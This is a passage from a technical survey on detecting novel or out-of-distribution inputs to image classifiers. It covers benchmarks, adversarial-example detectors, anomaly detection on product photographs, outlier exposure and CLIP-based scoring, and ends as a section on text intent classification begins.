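Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet-1K. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 of the dataset's validation photographs and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, using reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They decided that 962 photographs showed an ImageNet-1K class, and they could not settle another 980. The remaining 655 show objects from 522 classes outside ImageNet-1K. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, originally labelled as an electric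 ray. In more than half of the 655, the object is closely related to the class in the original label.

These novelties were collected by the same process as the familiar photographs, so differences in source should help a detector very little. The best supervised classifier had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, and ResNet-50 had 80.2%. No combination of model and score in the study, including models that use language, got below 51%. EVA02-L's best FPR@95 here was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO and 1.3 times as high as on the hardest of the older tests.

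The test is small, and its images were chosen because people once mistook them for familiar classes, so it is harder than a random sample of new objects. It may also be slightly unfair, because ImageNet-1K's training photographs came from a similar process and probably contain similar labeling mistakes. If so, some networks will have learned that a barb is an electric ray.

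## Odd appearance without new meaning, and the reverse

A barb that people mistook for an electric ray is new in meaning but ordinary in appearance. A dog photographed through a dirty lens is the reverse. Crossing appearance with meaning gives four cases for the cat–dog classifier:

| | Known meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | A clear photograph of a dog | A fox that resembles a dog |
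| Odd appearance | A blurred dog | An aeroplane |

An input is statistically novel if its measurable properties, such as brightness or texture, are rare in the training data. A detector that responded only to these properties would be right about the clear dog and the aeroplane, but wrong about the fox and the blurred dog. It would get a perfect score on a test made up only of clear dogs and aeroplanes.

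### Harmless changes that raise an alarm

Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, tested four detectors on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated it as more familiar than 99% of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but the photograph now rated as more familiar than only 95.3% of the new objects under MSP, 83.7% under energy, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct. A ViM threshold loose enough to accept the zoomed photograph would also accept 38.4% of the new objects, compared with 4.7% for MSP. One picture is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the many false alarms that ViM raised on corrupted photographs.

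Some of this response occurs even without training. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. Nothing can be familiar to an untrained network, so a sound score should have an AUROC of about 50% on any comparison, and on ImageNet-OOD the scores did. But the detectors scored badly blurred photographs as novel and very noisy ones as familiar, although both are badly damaged. The scores must have depended on properties of the pixels, perhaps the amount of fine detail. Training changes how a network responds, so this check does not show how much of a trained detector's score comes from the same properties.

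Detectors designed to catch adversarial examples have similar trouble. These examples are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. *Feature-Filter* (2021) argues that a good attack detector should let natural noise through.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried to catch artificial faces that had been altered to fool deepfake detectors. They cropped each picture in three ways and recorded how much each crop changed the outputs of eight deepfake detectors. A classifier trained on these 24 numbers separated altered pictures from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 98.1%. On the full test set of a competition, however, it raised many false alarms about real photographs, especially heavily compressed ones:

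| Estimated JPEG quality | Photographs | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

That makes about 1,600 false alarms on 6,002 photographs, or 27%. The researchers had to estimate the quality from the blocky patterns that compression leaves, but a smaller experiment supports their explanation. When they recompressed 20 real photographs, the 24 numbers changed in almost the same pattern as under an attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96, compared with only 0.67 to 0.77 for blurring.

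They next tried Mahalanobis distance in the features of two deepfake detectors, expecting attacks to lie farther out than compressed photographs. The attacks usually lay closer, and the AUROC for telling them from real photographs saved at quality 80 was 18.2% with one detector and 7.2% with the other. Combining distances from five layers gave a perfect AUROC in a trial with 100 pictures of each kind, but at full scale it caught none of the 1,002 altered pictures. After the researchers refitted the distance measure to the larger collection, typical distances were nearly seven times as large, so the boundary from the trial no longer applied.

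Detectors can avoid false alarms of this kind. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an attack detector that kept an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 99% when tested with Gaussian noise. But noise may be an easier case than compression, which resembled an attack more closely in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that mistakes on randomly corrupted images and mistakes on adversarial ones are two forms of the same phenomenon, so some overlap between the two is also to be expected. *Feature-Filter* avoids this overlap by counting noise as natural only if it leaves the network's prediction unchanged. Noise that changes the prediction may deserve a warning, even if it is accidental.

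### What the false alarms cost

Suppose a factory photographs 10,000 products a day, of which 10 are faulty. Its detector catches nine of the faulty products and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, or about 100. At two minutes per warning, an inspector spends about 3.6 hours a day checking them and finds about one fault for every 12 warnings.

Then a lamp starts to flicker, making a tenth of the good products look dark. The detector flags half of those, which adds about 500 false alarms to the 90 from well-lit products. Checking all the warnings takes 20 hours, and the inspector finds one fault for every 67.

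At that rate the checks are worthwhile only if missing a fault is worse than doing 67 checks. That is surely true of a missed lung disease, but probably not of a mislabeled bottle. The factory could make the detector less sensitive, but if poorly lit good products get higher novelty scores than well-lit faulty ones, the detector would stop flagging the faulty ones first.

### New meaning that leaves the output unchanged

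Research on attacks mostly concerns networks that are too sensitive, so that a change that should not matter alters the answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite fault. If $F(x)$ is a network's output and $o(x)$ is the label a person would give, excessive invariance means that there are inputs $x$ and $x^*$ for which

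$$F(x^*)=F(x)\quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*)\neq o(x).$$

To find such inputs, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as the logits for the ImageNet classes, and leaves the rest unused. The researchers joined the logits $z_s$ of one photograph to the unused numbers $z_n$ of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits as the first.

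MSP, energy and any other score computed from the logits would therefore rate that picture and the first photograph as equally familiar. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A search on a standard ResNet-152 also found approximately matching logits. These images were constructed, and a camera might never produce one.

The missing information was still inside the reversible network. A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, identified the class even better than the logits did. Jacobsen and colleagues explain this by splitting the information that an image contains about its label $y$:

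$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Ordinary training increases only the first term. Once the logits predict the training labels well, nothing pushes the network to use the remaining clues.

The researchers demonstrated the effect by adding one pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, at a position that indicated the digit's class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on the training set. When the pixel was removed at test time, the network's error rate was 73.8%, although the digits were still legible, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignored the digits' shapes.

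They reduced the reversible network's error rate without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7% by training it so that a second classifier could not predict the class from the unused numbers. This method moves more of the evidence about the training labels into the logits. It does not train the network to learn distinctions that are absent from those labels, so it would not obviously help with a fox.

### Small edits that turn one digit into another

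The new image can also be very close to the old one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited MNIST digits just enough to change how people read them. For each digit, they searched for the most similar image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the original. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but overly invariant networks still classified it as a 3.

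Forty people labelled the results. They all agreed on 98 of 100 unedited digits. When only some pixels changed, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits, and the successful edits altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, automatic edits succeeded 37% of the time and edits made by hand 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the edits that had changed people's answers. For edits that altered only some pixels, an ordinary network matched the new human label 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five networks designed to resist attacks. Another resistant network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It matched people's answers on 12% of the hand-made edits. The proof is correct, but it applies to accuracy against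 the original labels, which people no longer gave to many of the edited digits.

The digit 5 is one of the training classes, so these edits do not produce semantic novelty in the sense of an unseen class. In one way that makes the result more worrying, because the networks failed to detect a difference they had been explicitly trained on with labels.

### Whether sensitivity and invariance trade off

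A network can change its answer when an image's meaning hasn't changed, or keep its answer when the meaning has. Tramèr and colleagues argue that these two faults are linked whenever distance between images does not match difference in meaning. Suppose a smudge alters 40 pixels of a 3 and leaves it readable, while an edit of 20 pixels turns it into a 5. A network that keeps its answer under any change of up to 40 pixels will mislabel the 5, but one that keeps its answer only for changes of up to 19 pixels may mislabel the smudged 3. A novelty detector that measures distance in pixels has the same problem, since any threshold low enough to catch the 5 also flags the smudged 3.

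A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict. The researchers prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, you could label every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

In their experiments, the larger the changes they trained a network to withstand, the less often its labels for the edited digits matched people's. They suggest that the problem is hard to see on standard datasets because some crude features predict the class too well. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number.

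The link does not always hold, however. These tests used only MNIST, because at the time researchers could not make networks resist large changes on harder images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Engstrom and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that pairs of images with different meanings but nearly the same logits were harder to find for attack-resistant networks. This should help a detector that uses logits.

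### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

Some manufacturing defects can change what an image means without making it look unusual. MVTec LOCO, a benchmark of 3,644 product photographs, includes both structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, and logical anomalies. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes logical anomalies as violations of underlying constraints, such as a missing or misplaced object. One product in the benchmark is a box that should hold one pushpin in each of its 15 compartments. If one compartment holds two, the box is faulty even though every pin is normal.

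Early detectors were poor at finding logical anomalies. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 65.9% for f-AnoGAN, which is based on a generative model. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports 86.0% for GCAD, a method tailored to the benchmark, and 98.1% for PSAD, which learns to outline the parts from a few labelled images. GCAD's figure is an average of scores ranging from 100% on juice bottles to 56.0% on bags of screws, where many small parts look nearly identical. *SALAD* (2025) raised the best average across logical and structural anomalies by 3.0 points to 96.1%.

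Counting parts is not always enough to detect an anomaly. *TMUAD* (2025) reports that its method missed a box that had as many pins as compartments but had two pins in one compartment.

These scores come from photographs taken under controlled conditions. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested both mixed cases at once by changing the appearance of good and faulty products alike. They left each test photograph unchanged, darkened it by 20% to 60%, or shrank it by 5% to 15%, choosing at random. None of this affects whether the parts are correct. The AUROC figures for logical anomalies were these:

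| Detector | Original photographs | Randomly altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The first four detectors score a photograph at least partly by its distance from normal ones. At the strongest settings, SALAD and CSAD rated most good products more anomalous than a typical faulty product in an unaltered photograph.

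SALAD and CSAD failed for different reasons. Most of SALAD's loss, 23.3 of 34.1 points, arose because its scores shifted with the lighting or zoom, so a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of it. Most of CSAD's loss, 22.7 of 29.6 points, remained when Efe and Temizel compared only photographs taken under the same condition, so no choice of threshold would recover it.

Their own classifier learned to separate normal photographs from faulty copies of them. To make the copies, a person described each product, a language model suggested ways to break the rules, and an image editor applied one to each photograph. Because each copy came from a normal photograph, lighting did little to distinguish the copies from the originals. The version in the table was trained without changes of brightness or zoom, yet it lost only 0.7 points. A classifier can therefore be sensitive to meaning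 and still tolerate odd appearance, at least for two artificial changes on one benchmark. However, someone had to specify beforehand what counted as a fault, and the researchers did not separately test faults outside the suggested types.

High scores on MVTec LOCO may not carry over to other products either. For *VID-AD*, Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) photographed ten arrangements of objects, such as bolts, washers and nuts in separate bins, under five conditions that included dim light and cluttered backgrounds. CSAD averaged an AUROC of 66.2%, and six other visual detectors averaged between 37.8% and 57.4%.

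Nakata and colleagues attribute the failures to visual distraction, but their results only partly support this. Each detector was trained and tested under the same condition, and CSAD did no better on a plain white background (69.3%) than in dim light (69.4%). The rules themselves may have been too hard to learn from just 50 training photographs per task. The team's own method, which turns each picture into a written description of counts, positions and other relevant details, reached 83.1%.

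### Flagging only what matters to the task

If a blurred dog is still recognisable, perhaps a detector should stay silent about it. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a score that responds to a change only if the model is sensitive to it. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output and $p(x)$ the density of the training data. The score is

$$r(x)=\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x),$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ gives the direction in which the output rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and $\Delta f$ measures how sharply the output curves. On training data the score averages zero. If the test data have a different density, $q$, the average becomes

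$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

The second gradient describes how the data have shifted. If it is at right angles to the first, their dot product is zero and the shift goes undetected.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with a model that has learned to compute $x_2-x_1$ exactly from two inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian. Moving the data by 10 along the direction (1, 1) adds 7.1 to both inputs, which leaves the right answer unchanged, and the average score is zero. Moving the data by 10 along (1, −1) changes the right answer by 14.1, and the average score is also 14.1. A density detector cannot distinguish the two shifts, since both reduce the likelihood by the same amount. On MNIST, sliding the digits sideways or up and down left both the classifier's accuracy and the score almost unchanged, while rotating them reduced accuracy and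 raised the score.

TASTE had mixed results on wider tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its overall AUROC across attacks, corruptions and images from other datasets was 63.0%, the best of ten methods. On the other datasets alone, its AUROC was 76.5%, compared with 85.2% for energy, though TASTE had the lowest FPR@95. These benchmarks expect detectors to flag every corrupted image, even those the classifier still labels correctly, so they partly penalise a task-aware detector for working as intended.

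A more serious problem is that the formula uses the model's output, not the correct answer. In the example with two inputs, the two are the same because the model has learned exactly what the task requires. But a network with excessive invariance is insensitive to some changes that matter, and Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that their score can miss shifts at right angles to the model's sensitivity. On lung scans, such a detector might avoid many warnings about dim images, but it could also fail to flag a new disease whose signs the classifier had never learned to use.

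## Whether outside knowledge supplies the missing distinction

If a classifier never learned the signs of a new disease, knowledge from outside its training data could supply the missing distinction. That knowledge could come from images of other things, a network trained on a much larger collection, or language. Each source helps detect some kinds of novelty but not others, so choosing one requires guessing which kinds will appear.

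### Training on pictures of other things

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be uncertain about a chosen set of OOD examples. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ out of $K$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

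The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The right-hand term is a penalty that is smallest when an outlier gets the same probability for every class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.5 for images). If the cat–dog classifier gives an aeroplane 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the penalty before weighting is 1.52. If it gives 0.5 for each, the penalty is 0.69.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers came from a huge collection of small web pictures, minus the pictures that are also in CIFAR. For TinyImageNet and Places365, a set of scenes, they came from ImageNet's 22,000 classes, minus the images in ImageNet-1K. MSP's average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 90.6% on Places365. Those averages include noise and textures, which are easy to tell from photographs of objects or scenes. The gains on individual sets of new classes varied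 widely:

| Familiar set | Novel images | MSP | MSP with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| TinyImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
| Places365 | ImageNet objects | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The two Places365 rows come from the same network, trained with the same outliers. Training on pictures of objects made the network better at distinguishing objects from familiar scenes, but hardly better at detecting unfamiliar scenes. Outlier exposure therefore depends on new inputs differing from the familiar data in some of the same ways as the outliers.

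Detection depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of familiar images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other novelties no better than before. More varied outliers helped up to a point. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 CIFAR-100 classes gave an average precision of 78.5%, and 30 classes gave 85.1%, but going from 30 to 50 added only 0.2 points. In the text experiments, detection improved when the researchers first edited the outliers to look more like the familiar text. Without those edits, the network could reduce the loss by learning an easy cue to which collection a text came from, as a detector can when a test takes its novel inputs from a different dataset.

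Training on outliers also helped a generative model. Hendrycks and colleagues took a version of PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to give outliers a lower likelihood than familiar images. Its AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% on house numbers and from 52.4% to 68.5% on the new classes of CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is still well below what MSP achieves without outliers.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-50. Outlier exposure raised MSP's AUROC from 87.2% to 90.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.9% to 99.3% on TinyImageNet, but lowered it from 92.6% to 90.6% on MNIST digits. The test follows OpenOOD, whose usual outliers are ImageNet pictures prepared in much the same way as TinyImageNet, which probably explains the 99.3%. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random photographs not very informative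 for detecting small manufacturing faults on a benchmark of factory products, and lists very subtle anomalies among the problems that outlier exposure does not solve.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on known classes. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then tested them on known classes under covariate shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and other photographs of the same kinds of object (STL-10 and CINIC-10). Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10%. This may be because a network trained to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of pictures also gives them for a blurred dog. Some of the loss may be specific to the set-up, because STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain many ImageNet pictures, as do the outliers, so the network may have learned to give uncertain predictions for pictures from that source.

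The evidence on accuracy for ordinary test pictures conflicts. Li and colleagues report that accuracy also fell on these pictures. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 5.16% without outliers, 5.27% after a short period of extra training with them, and 4.26% when training included them from the start.

### A class for "none of these"

You could also add a "neither" class to the classifier and train it with pictures of other things. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix, since the classifier would then learn the required distinction between pictures that belong to one of the original classes and pictures that don't.

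Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It was good at rejecting bottles and cans, because they resemble the cups it had trained on, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues measured these resemblances by using a language model, BERT, to compare the class names.

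Two kinds of object are a tiny sample of everything else, so a broader class would catch more. But a fox is more like a dog than like almost anything else a designer would think to include, and a designer who did think of foxes could add a class for them. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried an extra class alongside outlier exposure and found that it detected novelty less well than spreading the probability over the known classes.

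Another option is to collect unlabelled pictures while the system is running, as Țifrea and colleagues did for their disagreeing ensembles. Nobody has to predict what the novelty will be, but it must already be common enough in those pictures to learn from. If a new disease appears in one scan in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no example, and will often contain only one.

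### Features from much larger collections

Engineers can start from a network already trained on a large, varied dataset instead of choosing outliers. Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported early gains from this in 2021, and Li and colleagues agree that larger networks and more pre-training data reliably improve benchmark results. A network trained on more kinds of data tends to learn more features, some of which may happen to separate a new class from the familiar ones. This assumes that something in the larger dataset made the necessary distinction useful to learn.

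Li and colleagues tested this on twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on a huge collection of web pictures. On ImageNet-OOD, larger networks learned more features that separated new classes from old, but the improvement was extremely slow. Even with the largest DINOv2, their linear probe fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

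They call this error irreducible because the probe could find no linear rule that separates the features of some new objects from those of familiar ones. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the probe at every size. Using the novel images to choose directions closed much of that gap, as it had with the smaller networks. So pre-training reduced how much of the distinction the representation lost, but it did not solve the problem of finding the right score.

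A comparison of 54 networks suggests that much of the benefit comes from having already learned the "new" classes during pre-training. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, MSP's AUROC on new classes rose roughly in line with accuracy. Above that, the pre-training data mattered more. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K had already learned the "new" classes of ImageNet-OOD as labelled categories, and they detected them much better than other networks with almost the same accuracy.

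### Scoring by class names

Captions are another source of distinctions. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose list is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this approach zero-shot because it requires no photographs of the familiar classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) traces the use of CLIP for novelty detection to the same 2021 work by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan.

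Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a score called maximum concept matching:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and the phrase for class $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. This is MSP with similarities in place of logits. In CLIP, a matching pair typically has a similarity of about 0.3 and a mismatched pair about 0.1. With $\tau=1$ and the classes cat and dog, a photograph of a dog might score 0.55. An aeroplane, which matches neither name, would score 0.50, and so would a photograph of a cat and a dog together, with a similarity of 0.3 to each name. The method uses outside knowledge about pictures and words, but like MSP it can flag an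 ambiguous picture as novel.

With ImageNet-1K as the familiar set, the average AUROC was 91.5% on tests that used photographs of wildlife, scenes and textures. To see how it copes with closer classes, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested it alongside its own score, LogitGap. That score is the average gap between the largest logit, $z'_1$, and the next largest ones:

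$$s_{\text{gap}}(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}(z'_1-z'_j).$$

Stopping at the $N$ largest leaves out classes that have nothing to do with the picture. A small set of familiar images, along with artificial novelties made by blending their features and adding noise, determines $N$. These were the FPR@95 figures with CLIP:

| Familiar classes | Novel images | Maximum concept matching | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
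| 10 ImageNet classes | 20 similar classes | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| The same 20 classes | The same 10 classes | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-OOD | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| All 1,000 classes | ImageNet-OOD | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The short lists are the strongest evidence that outside knowledge can supply a missing distinction. They include pairs such as dogs and wolves, and training on only ten classes would have done little to teach a network to tell them apart. CLIP was trained on captions that mentioned both animals, and it rejected nearly all the novel pictures in the easier direction.

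The advantage mostly disappears when the list has a thousand names. The last two rows use the same novel pictures, but an unfamiliar object is more likely to resemble something on a longer list. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD with MSP, so CLIP did about as well without training on the labelled photographs.

### Words for everything else

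Maximum concept matching compares a picture only with the names of familiar classes, although CLIP can compare it with any word. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added 10,000 "negative labels", nouns and adjectives from WordNet that name other things. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the total match that goes to familiar names:

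$$s_{\text{neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i}e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i}e^{c_i/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{\tilde c_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tilde c_j$ is the similarity to negative label $j$. The photograph of a cat and a dog now counts as familiar, because both matches add to the top of the fraction.

Suppose a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.15 to "cat", the only negative label is "aeroplane" at 0.10, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The score is almost 1, so the fox looks familiar. If the negative labels also include "fox", at 0.30, the score drops to 0.007. Detecting the fox as new therefore depends on having a negative label that fits the picture better than "dog" does.

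The selection rule tends to remove words close in meaning to the familiar names. Jiang and colleagues keep the most distant candidates because a photograph of a dog may also match "wolf" or "fox" well enough to cause a false alarm. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the idea to finding objects within pictures, likewise discards candidates such as "school bus" and "sofa" when they are too similar to known classes. Excluding close words reduces the risk of false alarms but makes it harder to notice a new class that resembles an old one.

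Because the list has so many words, a familiar picture may also match one of them by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the list into groups, calculate a score with each group and average the scores, so that a chance match affects only one group's score. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same grouping. NegLabel had an average AUROC of 94.2% on the standard ImageNet-1K tests, but most of the novel images in those tests are very different from the familiar ones.

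A language model can suggest the extra names instead. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, EOE, which uses one prompt for far-OOD tests, asking for broad subject areas, and another for near-OOD tests, asking for closely related classes. The researchers running the benchmark chose the prompt knowing which kind of test came next, but someone running a real system would have to guess which one to use.

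### What counts as new to a model trained on the web

Ming and colleagues define novelty relative to the task, so an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list, whatever was in the pre-training data. A fox can therefore count as novel even though CLIP was probably trained on thousands of fox images. This definition is clear and suits many purposes, but good results under it mainly show that CLIP can recognise things left off a list, which is a different ability from detecting something absent from its training data.

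Testing the second ability is hard because most leading developers do not publish their training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that defining novelty by category makes little sense for such models. The models learn from open-ended text rather than a fixed list of labels, so there is no clear boundary between concepts they have and have not learned. They propose asking instead how well training covered a concept, and they count an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form.

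The benchmark used two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each labelled object matched its picture. Its hard part contains about 18,000 questions about objects that both models scored as poor matches. Each question asks whether a picture does, or does not, contain a certain kind of object. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.95% on ordinary cases to 65.13% on hard ones, where guessing scores 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on hard cases from 63.5% to 73.5%, but reduced GPT-4o's accuracy even on ordinary ones.

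These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark also selects objects that two similar models handled poorly, which makes some drop almost certain. More importantly, it tests whether a model recognises common things such as cars and pedestrians, and a model could do this perfectly without ever flagging a new class. The benchmark does show that a model can fail to recognise some instances of a category even when that category was common in its training data.

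A disease that has just appeared is new in both senses, because it is missing from the doctor's list and from the pre-training data. It also has no name to use as a negative label. A description of its visible signs might still match the scan, but only if the model has learned to recognize those signs.

### Telling the domain from the class

Outside features are better at detecting some kinds of novelty than others. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues study networks trained on a single domain, or broad kind of image, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. Knowing that a picture is an X-ray does not help tell one disease from another, so training may discard the features that identify X-rays. The network might then accept a handwritten digit as an X-ray.

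Their theorem splits an image into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and assumes that the two are independent and that every training image has the same domain. If the network's features $z$ contain everything needed to predict the class and minimise the information bottleneck loss, then $I(x_d;z)=0$. The argument is the same as for label blindness, but with class labels instead of the substitute task. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that calls Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur because colour never helped it tell dinosaurs apart.

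This result does not by itself explain the failure, because mutual information is an average over a particular set of data. If a feature never varies in the training data, its mutual information with anything is zero there, even if the network would respond strongly to a change in that feature. Zero mutual information over the training images therefore does not show how the network will respond to a digit.

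Their repair is a filter that works in two stages:

1. A copy of DINOv2 that has had no training on the task measures the distance from the new image to its 50th-nearest training image. If the distance exceeds a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images, the detector flags the image as coming from another domain.
2. An ordinary detector, using features from the network trained on the task, checks the remaining images for new classes.

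Yang and colleagues tested this on eleven datasets, including tissue slides, satellite photographs, playing cards and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes from each, with five different random choices, and also tested images from other domains. The table gives average AUROC figures for a ResNet-50, leaving out one dataset, of rocks, that behaved differently:

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
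|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, pre-trained features | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| MSP | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, task features | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis, task features | 78.4% | 94.4% |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 99.2% |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis | 78.6% | 96.3% |

The pre-trained features had an FPR@95 of 0.9% on images from other domains, but 79.7% on new classes from the same domain. After Yang and colleagues trained a copy of DINOv2 on each dataset's labels, its nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 65.1% to 75.8% on new classes but fell from 99.6% to 91.0% on other domains. The filter avoids this trade-off by keeping both sets of features, but it barely improves detection of new classes.

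The results fit a partial loss of domain information better than a complete one. For a network trained on colon tissue, MSP had an FPR@95 of 96.1% on textures, while Mahalanobis distance had 13.2%. Both scores come from the same network, so its features must have contained much of the difference that MSP missed. On chest X-rays, MSP did well (3.3%) and another score, ReAct, did badly (41.0%). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the lost information directly.

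The filter also requires a reasonably uniform domain. The rock dataset included oddities such as a marble countertop, which raised the distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. With that threshold, the FPR@95 on images from other domains was 52.5%. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced it to 27.9% but caused more false alarms about ordinary rocks.

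A hospital could use such a filter to keep chest X-rays from reaching a classifier of tissue slides. A slide of an unknown kind of tissue would normally pass the filter because it comes from the right domain. Detecting it would then depend on the features the classifier learned from the known kinds of tissue.

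## Text that reads as usual but says or asks something new

Suppose an airline trains a program to sort customers' messages into "book a flight", "change a flight" and "cancel a flight". One customer uses heavy slang to ask for a seat to Oslo. The style is new, but "book a flight" still fits. Another customer asks for a meal voucher in much the same words that everyone else uses, but none of the labels fits.

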